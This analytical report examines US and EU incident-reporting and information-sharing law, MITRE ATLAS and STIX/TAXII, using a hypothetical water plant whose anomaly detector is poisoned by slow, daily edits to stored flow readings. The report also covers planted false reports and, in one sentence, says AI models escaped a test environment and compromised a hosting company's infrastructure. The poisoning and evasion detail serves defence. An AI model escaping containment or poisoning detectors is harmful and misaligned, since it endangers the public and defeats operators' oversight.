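Congress tried to reduce these risks through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called "CISA 2015" but separate from the agency CISA. The law lets companies share information about threats and defences with one another and with the government. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists its main protections against antitrust liability, other legal claims over authorised sharing, and disclosure under federal and state law. Companies must remove personal information from what they share.

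The law also covers legal privilege and confidential business information, according to Mondaq's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion*. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) adds that the law has safeguards on how regulators use the information.

The protection covers sharing information about an incident, not the incident itself. If the poisoned detector let a tank overflow, the law would not stop a neighbour from suing over the flood. The antitrust exemption would let the detector vendors exchange details of the tampered meter, but it would not cover an agreement to boycott the meter's maker.

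CRS notes that the law does not specifically address AI. It also says the law's definitions do not explicitly cover operational technology, but this seems too strong, because the definition of an information system names industrial control systems, including SCADA systems and programmable logic controllers. The law also defines a cybersecurity threat broadly enough to include unauthorised action that damages the integrity of stored information. An intruder who poisons a detector by rewriting readings in the historian fits that description, even though the law never mentions training data.

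It is less certain that the law covers a tampered meter, where the intruder may never touch a computer. It probably does not cover the hour of attack data that entered the training set through a clock error, since nobody tried to cause it. A company might therefore hesitate to share a case of contamination before it knows the cause, although that is when a warning would help other plants most. A new definition that mentioned training data and models would remove some of this doubt with little downside.

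Congress passed the law for ten years and has let it lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A temporary funding bill then extended the law to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

If the law lapses again, companies can still share information, but the law will not protect new exchanges. Mayer Brown explained during the first lapse that earlier exchanges remained protected. A warning that a water company sent on 10 December would therefore stay protected, but a follow-up sent on 12 December would not be.

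On 1 November, 35 industry groups, including several electricity associations, asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to renew the cyber-threat sharing law for ten years. Section 1706 of the House version would do this (Riley, *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*). The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not passed one. Bureaucracy Times reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, will accept a long renewal only if it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Two other senators want a ten-year extension with no additions.

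Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that by December key lawmakers feared the defence bill itself might fail for the first time in decades, because of disputes over the Iran war and military spending. Another temporary funding bill looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and it could extend the law for a few months, as earlier ones did. Such extensions keep the law in force, but a company that wants to build an automatic link to an ISAC or sign a three-year sharing agreement needs to know which rules will apply later.

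The White House has begun to consider other ways to encourage reports. On 12 November its AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could reveal vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Advisers can propose such protection, but preventing private companies from suing would require a law.

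### ANCHOR-CI and private meetings with government

Alerts are not enough for some problems, which agencies and companies need to discuss. For almost twenty years, US agencies and infrastructure companies could do so under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which exempted their meetings from the usual public-access rules for advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025.

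CISA replaced it in the summer of 2026 with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes ANCHOR-CI as an advisory framework with four types of council. Its authority lasts two years, and the Homeland Security secretary can extend that period.

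Andersen had told reporters in February that CIPAC's charter had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. He expected the replacement to allow groups on particular topics, such as operational technology security, and to include operators that had no clear place under CIPAC. Such a group could bring together water companies, detector vendors and CISA to agree on what a poisoning report should contain.

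ANCHOR-CI can't replace an ISAC or the 2015 law. Its councils advise the department and exchange good practice, but they don't watch for attacks around the clock. An operator that described a poisoned detector at a meeting would still want the 2015 law's protections for any technical details it shared.

### Evidence on voluntary sharing

The best-documented test of voluntary sharing is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), CISA's free system for sending technical warnings between machines. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. CISA's server then sends the participant indicators, such as the address of a malicious website, and the participant can send back its own. CRS notes that most of the indicators come from government agencies.

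*Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the 2015 law had helped the exchange of threat information. Before the law, companies had no readily available way to share it with the government. GAO also cited a 2023 review by the intelligence agencies' inspector general, which found that federal agencies' information sharing was timely and adequate. But long-standing barriers remained, and CISA was still working on data quality, delays and the difficulty of connecting to AIS.

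The Homeland Security inspector general assessed AIS much less favourably in September 2024. The number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, and participation had fallen too. One important federal contributor had stopped sending data because of security concerns, and CISA had no adequate plan to recruit and keep others.

The two findings are compatible because GAO looked mainly at whether agencies had followed the law and built the required tools, while the inspector general measured how much information passed through one of those tools. The drop happened while the law was fully in force, so legal protection alone did not keep people sharing.

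Experience since the first lapse suggests the same. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security companies, has seen little change without a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times. His members have strong commercial reasons to exchange data, and their group has its own rules. A town water company with no such agreement might react differently, so his observation doesn't settle whether the law matters. Industry groups that want a renewal argue that fast sharing depends on legal certainty, but they have an interest in keeping their legal protection.

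Trust seems to matter at least as much as the law. At a security conference covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Denise Anderson, who leads the health sector's ISAC, recalled that in the early days of the banks' centre, banks were reluctant to put their names to reports, which discouraged others from sharing. Members shared more once they could see who else was sharing. E-ISAC's anonymous approach protects a company that fears its regulator, but members may also want to know that their peers are contributing. A centre could meet both needs by publishing a list of active contributors without linking them to particular reports.

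Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC warned at the same event that automation could fill the exchanges with poor-quality warnings. She worried that AI analysis would break the chain of custody, the record of where information came from and who handled it. This is a serious concern for poisoning reports because a false warning about a popular flow meter could lead dozens of plants to discard good training data, and an attacker might send one for that purpose.

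There is less evidence on AI threats specifically. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI, and it lists better threat sharing among its policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. These are expert opinions, and no public figures appear to show how often operators have warned one another about poisoned training data.

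The AIS totals would be a poor measure of useful warnings because they count indicators. An attacker can change a network address in minutes, and a list of false flow values from one plant is of little use at another with different pumps. A two-page account of how an intruder used an engineering account to shift the readings, and which log entries revealed the intrusion, would add almost nothing to the total, but it could prompt a hundred water companies to check their data historians before the next retraining.

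## Compulsory incident reports and whether a poisoned model triggers one

A water company can keep quiet about a poisoned detector under a voluntary scheme, but four laws, one American and three European, require certain organisations to report incidents. None has a reporting trigger specific to corrupted training data, so the company's lawyers would have to decide whether the poisoning falls under a broader term such as "substantial cyber incident" or "serious harm".

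### Four duties compared

The American law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The European laws are the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and the NIS2 Directive, which sets security duties for important services. Many European reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What other operators learn |
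|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Covered infrastructure organisations | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | Warnings and trends that CISA draws from reports |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Covered organisations, including larger water suppliers | Incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | CSIRT or national authority | Whatever the CSIRT passes on; ENISA receives anonymised summaries |
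| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of digital products | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting the product's security | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, then a final report | CSIRT and ENISA | Manufacturers must inform affected users |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Serious harm, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Nothing directly; national authorities inform the Commission |

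No company has to report under CIRCIA yet, because the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026, then set a new target of September, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It missed that target too. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that the review was still going on 11 November. Until the final wording is known, any reading of CIRCIA has to rely on the 2024 proposal.

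CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The proposal generally leaves out small businesses but covers some categories regardless of size. It includes drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the town's plant would probably be covered and many village systems would not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that CISA could issue subpoenas and that organisations would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years.

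NIS2 applies through national laws and mostly covers organisations with at least 50 staff or a comparable turnover. A utility with three office staff would usually fall outside it unless its government chose to include it.

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026, fifteen months before most of the law, according to Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). It also covers products sold before the main start date, so a detector's age doesn't exempt its vendor.

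A detector vendor probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the Omnibus of July 2026 did not postpone the article itself. But the European Union postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 for critical infrastructure. The exemption for older systems also covers incident reports, so some designs could stay outside the duty for years.

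### Three versions of the water-plant case

Suppose an intruder uses the stolen engineering account to lower the stored flow readings throughout May. The water company might find the false values before it puts June's detector into use. Or it might run the poisoned detector all month and learn afterward that the detector had failed to raise some alarms, although nothing went wrong at the plant. Or the detector might miss an attack on the chlorine dosing, and unsafe water might reach people's homes.

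The table assumes that each law is in full effect and covers the plant or the vendor. It also assumes that the detector can stop the pumps, because a vendor whose detector only alerts staff to intruders would usually have no duty under Article 73.

| Duty | False values found before use | A month of missed alarms, no harm | Unsafe water |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Arguable; water company to CISA | Probably, once the company suspects an intruder | Yes, to CISA |
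| NIS2 | Probably not; voluntary notice possible | Arguable; water company to CSIRT or authority | Yes, to CSIRT or authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if the attack exploited the vendor's product | Same test | Same test; vendor to CSIRT and ENISA |
| AI Act | No | No | Yes, if serious harm followed and no exception applies; vendor to market surveillance authority |

**False values found before use.** According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), an event is a cyber incident under CIRCIA only if it actually jeopardises, "without lawful authority", an information system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. The rewritten flow readings fit this description, but the clock error does not, because no one acted unlawfully.

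The incident must also be substantial. A substantial loss of integrity, a serious impact on safety or a significant disruption of operations can each be enough. The company could argue that the pumps ran normally and that it restored the readings from a backup the same day. CISA could answer that an intruder had write access to the plant's main record for 28 days. The company would be wise to report, but it would have a respectable argument against it.

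Under NIS2, an incident includes any event that compromises the integrity of stored data, whether or not an attacker caused it, so the clock error could count as well. But the company has to report only significant incidents. False values that an engineer has already removed can hardly cause severe disruption, though the intruder's access might still be dangerous if nobody has closed the account.

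The company could still tell its CSIRT voluntarily. Article 30 of NIS2 allows voluntary notices of incidents, threats and near misses, and sending one must not create extra obligations for the sender. Article 29 also requires governments to ensure that organisations can exchange threat information through voluntary arrangements. Several European water companies could use such an arrangement to compare suspicious edits to their historians. Members must tell the authorities that they take part.

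**A month of missed alarms.** The case for a report under CIRCIA is stronger here because the plant relied for a month on a detector that an intruder had weakened, which could count as a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations. Under NIS2, reporting depends on whether the incident was capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage. National authorities could reasonably disagree about that, because a weakened detector makes another attack easier but does not cause a flood by itself.

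The vendor's duty under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on what the attacker exploited. The Act broadly defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a threat can exploit. A detector that learns from false readings without any check arguably has such a susceptibility. The vendor would then have 24 hours from learning of the attack to send its first warning, even if the attack had caused no harm. The vendor could reply that the intruder had abused a customer's account and that the product had learned from the data it received, as designed.

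If the authorities accepted the broader view, Article 14 would help other plants more than the other three duties would, because the vendor would have to inform affected users. But the vendor can't report an attack it doesn't know about, so the water company's contract with the vendor should specify who tells whom, and how quickly.

Once the water is unsafe, both CIRCIA and NIS2 would almost certainly require a report. Drinking-water rules would also require warnings about the water, but not about the model.

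Unsafe water alone may not trigger a report under the AI Act. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. If the company restored a safe supply in two days and nobody fell seriously ill, the vendor could argue that it had nothing to report. DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticised the vagueness of these terms.

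If people did fall seriously ill, the vendor would have to report the incident once it had established a causal link with the detector, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the water company became aware of the incident. The vendor may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

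This last rule matters for a detector that the plant replaces every month. If the water company retrained on 1 July and kept no copy of June's model, it could destroy the best evidence of what had gone wrong. It could do so without breaking the rule, which applies to the provider, and the provider may be the vendor. The water company and the vendor should agree in advance to freeze the model and its training data after any incident.

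### When another law takes over

Article 73(9) narrows the duty further. If a provider of AI for critical infrastructure already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Latham & Watkins (2025) reads the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 as applying this limit to the critical-infrastructure sectors that NIS2 covers. The Commission intended the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but no final version appears to be public.

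On that reading, a poisoned detector could make people in a town ill without any report reaching the AI authority. The water company would notify its CSIRT under NIS2, which would record a cyber incident at a water plant. Whether anyone examined the detector's training would depend on what the CSIRT asked.

The paragraph's wording suggests a narrower exception that depends on the provider's duties rather than the sector. A software vendor may not be covered by NIS2 even though its customer is. But a water company that had become the provider by connecting the detector to its pumps could rely on the exception.

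A third European law could apply to the same event. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) points to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers water and requires reports of disrupted essential services within 24 hours. Under the draft guidance, deployers would also have to tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). A water company with a contaminated supply could therefore have to notify several recipients within the first day.

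### Why a slow loss of accuracy rarely starts the clock

Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) illustrates the American rule with a water utility where an operator notices a control system communicating with the outside world. Nobody knows whether this is an attack, but the operator has something to investigate. A poisoned detector gives no such sign, because it leaves no record when it fails to raise an alarm.

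The water company can look for the problem by replaying its twenty simulated attacks. If April's detector caught 19 of them and June's catches 13, the company knows that its detector is worse, but not whether an intruder, a faulty meter or ordinary drift caused the decline.

CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period begins when the company reasonably believes a reportable incident has happened. Mondaq describes this as a lower standard than a confirmed conclusion, though the belief still needs a factual basis. A poor score alone probably wouldn't meet that standard, but an audit log with 28 days of unexplained edits probably would. If an engineer took three weeks to get to the log, the company could report on time and still be almost a month too late to warn another utility with the same intruder.

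The rules also favour companies that don't test their detectors, because a company that tests every new one will sometimes find a problem and have to consider a report. Without testing, a company can use a poisoned model for a year without forming any belief about it. Neither CIRCIA nor Article 73 requires the monthly test that would reveal the poisoning.

Gradual attacks have another advantage, because each day's change to the flow readings is tiny and only the total ruins the detector. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that a single system and a single occurrence cause each incident. They want the guidance to cover cumulative incidents and failures that spread between systems. In one of their examples, false data in connected AI systems that control a power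 grid could lead to cascading outages. Their main concern is AI agents that interact with one another, but their point about single occurrences applies well to slow poisoning.

### The case for a duty specific to AI

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73, along with accountability, quick action and public trust. The definition of a serious incident makes early detection difficult, because the provider reports only after serious harm has occurred. A duty to report poisoning before it causes harm would serve that aim better.

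A general cyber report may also omit details that other operators need. In November, CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports, with questions on malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. These questions would help the water company describe the stolen account. Operators at other plants would also want to know which signals the intruder changed, how slowly, and which attacks the new detector then missed.

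In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that later ones may not be. The incident was far more conspicuous than a drifting flow reading at a waterworks would be.

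Most of the objections come from the dispute over CIRCIA. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* reports that many commenters asked CISA to reduce the scope and burden of the proposal, clarify its terms and align it with other federal rules. The commenters were discussing cyber incidents in general, but their complaints would apply more strongly to a duty to report AI incidents.

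The best argument against a trigger based on accuracy alone is that detectors often become less accurate for reasons other than an attack. If every fall in accuracy had to be reported, and one in a hundred of the 316,000 organisations covered by CIRCIA filed one report a month, CISA would receive almost 38,000 a year. Its analysts would have trouble finding the few real attacks among them.

At a small utility, the engineer who has to write the report is probably also the one who has to remove the false readings and restore the detector. Time spent on the report is easier to justify after a confirmed intrusion than after a disappointing test score.

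The US and EU governments both accept that companies already face too many similar duties. US National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposed rule exempts organisations that report to another federal agency if that agency has a sharing agreement with CISA. In the Omnibus, the European Union called for supervision that avoids overlaps and inconsistent interpretations. A new AI authority with its own form and deadline would add to the overlap.

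A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. An operator would report any confirmed, unauthorised change to the training data of a model that it uses for safety or security, whether or not the change caused harm. It would report to the agency that already receives its cyber reports and answer a few extra questions about the model. Drift and clock errors would not count, so the number of reports should stay small.

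This would settle the arguable cases, including the false values that the water company found before using the detector. It would not affect a company that never checks its historian. A regulator would also have to require such checks, and small utilities would need to know how to do them.

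## MITRE ATLAS and what a shared report of an AI attack contains

Whether an operator reports a poisoned detector voluntarily or because a law requires it, the recipient has to understand what the attacker did. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of methods of attacking AI systems. Each method has a name and a number, so a water company and a bank can describe it in the same words. MITRE also set up AI Incident Sharing, which passes anonymised incident reports to a restricted group.

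### How the catalogue works

ATLAS contains four main kinds of entry. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from working. A case study traces one attack through the techniques the attacker used.

The May 2026 release of ATLAS had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also counts 35 mitigations. In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists wider coverage of large language models and AI agents as one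 of the main results of recent work, so the higher totals don't mean that ATLAS is much more useful to a water plant.

The entry that matters most to the plant is MITRE's AML.T0020, *Poison Training Data*. The attacker changes the data or its labels, either through a compromised supplier or after breaking into the system. This hides a weakness in the model, which the definition says a backdoor trigger later activates. The definition is too narrow for the slow poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied, which needs no trigger, so an engineer who took it literally might look for a trigger that doesn't exist.

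The mitigations for this technique include cleaning the training data, validating the model, and recording each dataset's source and every change to it. Such records would cover the plant's historian, whereas ETSI's provenance rule covers only public data. But ATLAS is a reference work, so its mitigations are voluntary.

MITRE also rates each technique by the evidence behind it. The lowest rating, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting. The next is "demonstrated", and the highest is "realized". Poison Training Data is rated "realized", but that rating applies to the technique in general and doesn't mean that anyone has used it against a factory or a waterworks.

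### The link to ATT&CK for industrial control systems

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. ATT&CK has separate matrices, or tables of tactics and techniques, for business IT ("Enterprise"), mobile devices and industrial control systems (ICS). ATLAS takes 14 tactics from ATT&CK and adds two. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, including through the physical place where its data is collected, so it would cover tampering with a flow meter. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as poisoning the target model or training a copy of it to practise on.

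ATLAS is connected more closely to ATT&CK Enterprise, the matrix for business systems, than to the ICS matrix for industrial systems. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) describe how they combined the ATLAS data with ATT&CK Enterprise, but they don't mention the ICS matrix. The tactics in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) also refer to their Enterprise equivalents.

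An analyst at the water company would therefore have to combine entries from three matrices by hand. The Enterprise matrix describes how an intruder takes over a workstation and an account. ATLAS covers the false flow readings that corrupt the next detector, and the ICS matrix covers a later attack on the pumps. A report that used only the ICS matrix could describe the overflow but not explain why no alarm sounded.

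MITRE is still expanding the industrial part. It added sub-techniques to the ICS matrix in April, according to that month's *Updates* (2026). The October release, described in a separate *Updates* (2026), added industrial techniques for running malicious code and controlling compromised systems, and new entries on campaigns against American water utilities.

### Known cases of poisoning

MITRE labels each ATLAS case study as either an incident or an exercise, although CyberDefenders describes them all as real attacks. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, which uses a copy of the data from May 2026, lists three case studies of that technique, two of which are incidents.

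| Case | Date in ATLAS | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 2016 | Incident | Users bombarded a Microsoft chatbot with abuse until it produced similar messages |
| VirusTotal | 2020 | Incident | Someone submitted many altered copies of one ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform |
| Split-view attack | 2024 | Exercise | Researchers showed that an attacker could buy expired web domains and replace parts of ten popular datasets |

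Tay is the only case that clearly shows an attack changing the behaviour of a model in use. The VirusTotal summary describes suspicious samples but doesn't mention any detector that failed because of them.

A broader definition of poisoning would raise the total. In the PoisonGPT exercise, for example, researchers altered a finished language model so that it gave a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. ATLAS also has a case study from the security company Trend Micro on how a compromised supplier could poison a model's development pipeline.

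The Israeli security think tank INSS (2026) lists similar cases, including Tay, attacks on web-scale datasets, the Pravda network's poisoning of Wikipedia and AI systems, and a 2018 research study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None of these is industrial. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, checked surveys and analyst reports and found no figure for how often poisoning happens.

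These lists are too short to rule out that someone has poisoned an industrial model. Everyone could read Tay's messages, and Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within 24 hours. A poisoned detector is much harder to notice, and a company that found one might never disclose it. Kravchik and colleagues showed that such an attack can work in an experiment, but its frequency can't be estimated from public records.

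### How AI Incident Sharing handles a report

MITRE announced AI Incident Sharing on 2 October 2024. Anyone can submit a report through a public website, and MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership of the trusted group that receives reports (MITRE, 2024). MITRE compares the scheme to its public list of software vulnerabilities and to a database the aviation industry uses to share safety information.

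The scheme accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks. The water company could therefore report the hour of attack data that a clock error let into its training set, although many of the legal definitions of an incident would exclude it. It could also report contaminated data before it knew the cause.

A report can describe the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the organisation detected the incident. According to IT Brew (2024), MITRE requires few fields to encourage submissions, and removes identifying details before passing reports on. A short form suits a utility with three office staff, but if the sender fills in only the required fields, other plants may learn that a detector failed without learning what to check.

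*Position* (2024) proposes its own format for AI incident reports, with more detail on the system's intended purpose, its supply chain and the security measures already in place. Knowing the security measures would be especially useful in poisoning cases. If the water company reported that it had removed every logged incident before retraining, other plants would learn that this filter had not been enough.

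It is hard to tell how well the scheme works. MITRE's announcement names the companies that helped to build it but doesn't list the organisations that receive reports. In 2026 Cunningham and Dotter thanked 16 contributors to the wider project, including five banks, Microsoft, several security companies and Siemens, a large maker of industrial controllers. None was a water or electricity company. Cunningham and Dotter also didn't give the number of incident reports, so an operator can't judge from their account how many useful warnings a year membership would bring.

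### STIX and TAXII

Security teams receive too many warnings to copy each one into their tools by hand. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a common format for writing threat intelligence so that software can read it, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for delivering it. OASIS, an international standards body, publishes both.

A STIX message is a bundle of objects with links between them. One object might describe a malicious file, a second the technique the attacker used, and a third the recommended response. The links record how the objects relate, for example that the file is a sign of the technique. An object can also include a date, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and a mark that limits who may receive it.

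With TAXII, a sharing centre stores these objects in collections on a server. A member's software logs in over an encrypted connection and downloads any objects added since it last connected. If a new object contains the hash of a malicious file, the member's security tools can search every computer for that file within minutes. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing uses both standards.

STIX handles conventional traces better than AI-specific ones. Version 2.1 has built-in types for files, software and user accounts, but none for a trained model or a training dataset. A sender can describe a model as a file or define new fields with the standard's extension mechanism, but new fields help only if the recipient's software supports them.

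ATLAS provides some of the missing vocabulary. Colter and colleagues published its matrix as a STIX 2.1 bundle and also used STIX as the basis for recording AI incidents. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, offers ATLAS techniques as entries for MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence. A report can therefore link to the technique Poison Training Data by its number, which software in another country can recognise.

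The other plant can't tell from the number what the poisoned data looked like, so the sender has to describe the pattern in text, and an engineer has to read it.

### A constructed report from the water plant

The report below is invented. It continues the case in which an intruder took over an engineer's workstation in May and lowered the stored flow readings. It adds that he got in through a tampered update to the vendor's data-export tool.

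| Field | Constructed entry | What another plant can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Anomaly detector for drinking-water treatment, retrained from scratch each month on 30 days of data | Check whether its own detector learns in the same way |
| Vendor package | Data-export tool, version 4.2.1, with the hash of the tampered installer | Search its computers for the file |
| Access path | Engineer's workstation to historian, through an account with write permission | Review that account's edits and remove the permission |
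| Data affected | Stored flow readings only; live screens showed true values | Compare stored flow with tank levels |
| Pattern | Readings lowered by a further 0.2 per cent each day for 28 days | Search for a similar trend |
| Existing defences | Filter that removed alarms and logged incidents | Stop relying on such a filter alone |
| Effect | New detector caught 13 of 20 simulated attacks; the earlier one caught 19 | Run a similar test, especially with low flows |
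| Response | Closed the account, restored the readings and went back to April's detector | Check that it has a clean backup |
| ATLAS techniques | AI Supply Chain Compromise; Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Look up mitigations |
| Certainty | Audit log confirms the edits; attacker's identity unknown | Decide how far to act on the report |
| Sharing mark | TLP:AMBER | Limit who sees it |

**The vendor package** is probably the most valuable field, because every customer may have installed the same file. In an ATLAS case study from December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and an automatic installer chose the malicious one. PyTorch's warning named the component, so users could check whether they had it. They could not have done so if the warning had mentioned only a compromised supplier. An anonymised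 report therefore has to keep the vendor's name and the package's exact version, even though the vendor may object.

A **model hash** helps if the vendor sends the same model file to all its customers. Another plant can then check its copy against the hashes of the tampered and genuine files. The detector that the water plant trained on 1 June exists nowhere else, so its hash would never match a file at another site. The company should keep that hash as evidence but leave it out of the warning.

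The report should describe the access path by stating what the account could do and which connection it used. These details are useful to other plants because many will have an engineering account that can rewrite the historian. Few will have the same network addresses, and sharing those or the account's name would mainly help someone planning another attack on the same plant.

**The sensor and the pattern.** The type of sensor tells other engineers which physical check to try. For flow, they can use the water balance of a tank:

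change in stored volume = (inflow − outflow) × time

By the 28th day, the readings in the example are 5.6 per cent too low. If the true inflow is 200 cubic metres an hour, the historian leaves out 11.2 cubic metres an hour, or about 269 a day, but the tank level still reflects that water. If the two records normally agree to within 2 per cent, the gap would start to stand out after about ten days, well before the next retraining. To hide it, the intruder would also have to change the tank levels or the outflow. This test wouldn't work for chlorine readings, but an engineer could compare those with laboratory samples.

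The company should give the size of the change as a percentage, which engineers elsewhere can apply to their own flows.

The practice of hashing data daily is useful to share, but a hash of the plant's May readings would not help anyone else, because no other plant will have the same rows.

### False and planted reports

A scheme that lets anyone submit a report will receive some that are wrong, probably mostly through honest mistakes. An engineer might mistake a seasonal change for slow poisoning, or blame an intruder for edits a colleague made after replacing a meter. Neither MITRE's announcement nor the account by Colter and colleagues explains how staff verify a submission before they pass it on.

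An attacker could also submit a misleading report. It might call a genuine software update malicious so that plants remove it and go back to an older version the attacker knows how to exploit. Or it might contain a real warning with a link to a fake repair tool. Anonymity makes both attacks easier because recipients can't tell whether a report came from a respected utility or a new account. The sharing centre can reduce this risk by privately checking the sender's identity and telling members that it has done so.

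In the VirusTotal case, McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, but the samples had the same compile time and very similar code. Someone had used a tool to produce variants of a single file. Similarly, ten reports about a flow meter could all come from one person. Recipients should look for copied wording and identical technical details, and ask whether any two senders found the problem independently.

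A STIX confidence score doesn't establish that a report is true, because the sender chooses the score. TAXII's encrypted connection protects the report on its way from the server but doesn't verify its contents.

The water company can usually test a warning against its own evidence. It can ask the vendor for the hash of the genuine installer, using a phone number from its contract, not the report. It can also search its audit log for the described edits and calculate the water balance for the past month. If all three checks find nothing, the plant may still be at risk, but the company has no reason yet to discard its data.

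The company should require more proof for actions that could do more damage. Searching a log takes an hour or two and does no damage, so even a weak report justifies it. Deleting a month of flow readings could leave the next detector with too little data to learn from. It is safer to set the suspect rows aside and keep the previous detector running until the report is confirmed. STIX lets a sender update or revoke an object, and software that receives the correction should undo any automatic block based on the original.

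The company should not let a shared feed remove rows from its training data automatically. Otherwise an attacker could change what the detector learns without entering the plant's network. He could falsely report that a certain pattern of low flow was poisoned, and the plant's own script would delete the genuine examples.

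## A contamination test of eleven detectors on water-treatment data

If attack data gets into a water company's training set, the damage depends heavily on the type of detector trained on it. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues at Ontario Tech University in Canada published a comparison of eleven types on data from a small water-treatment plant. With 1 per cent contamination, some detectors lost more than half their score, while others hardly changed.

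### The SWaT testbed

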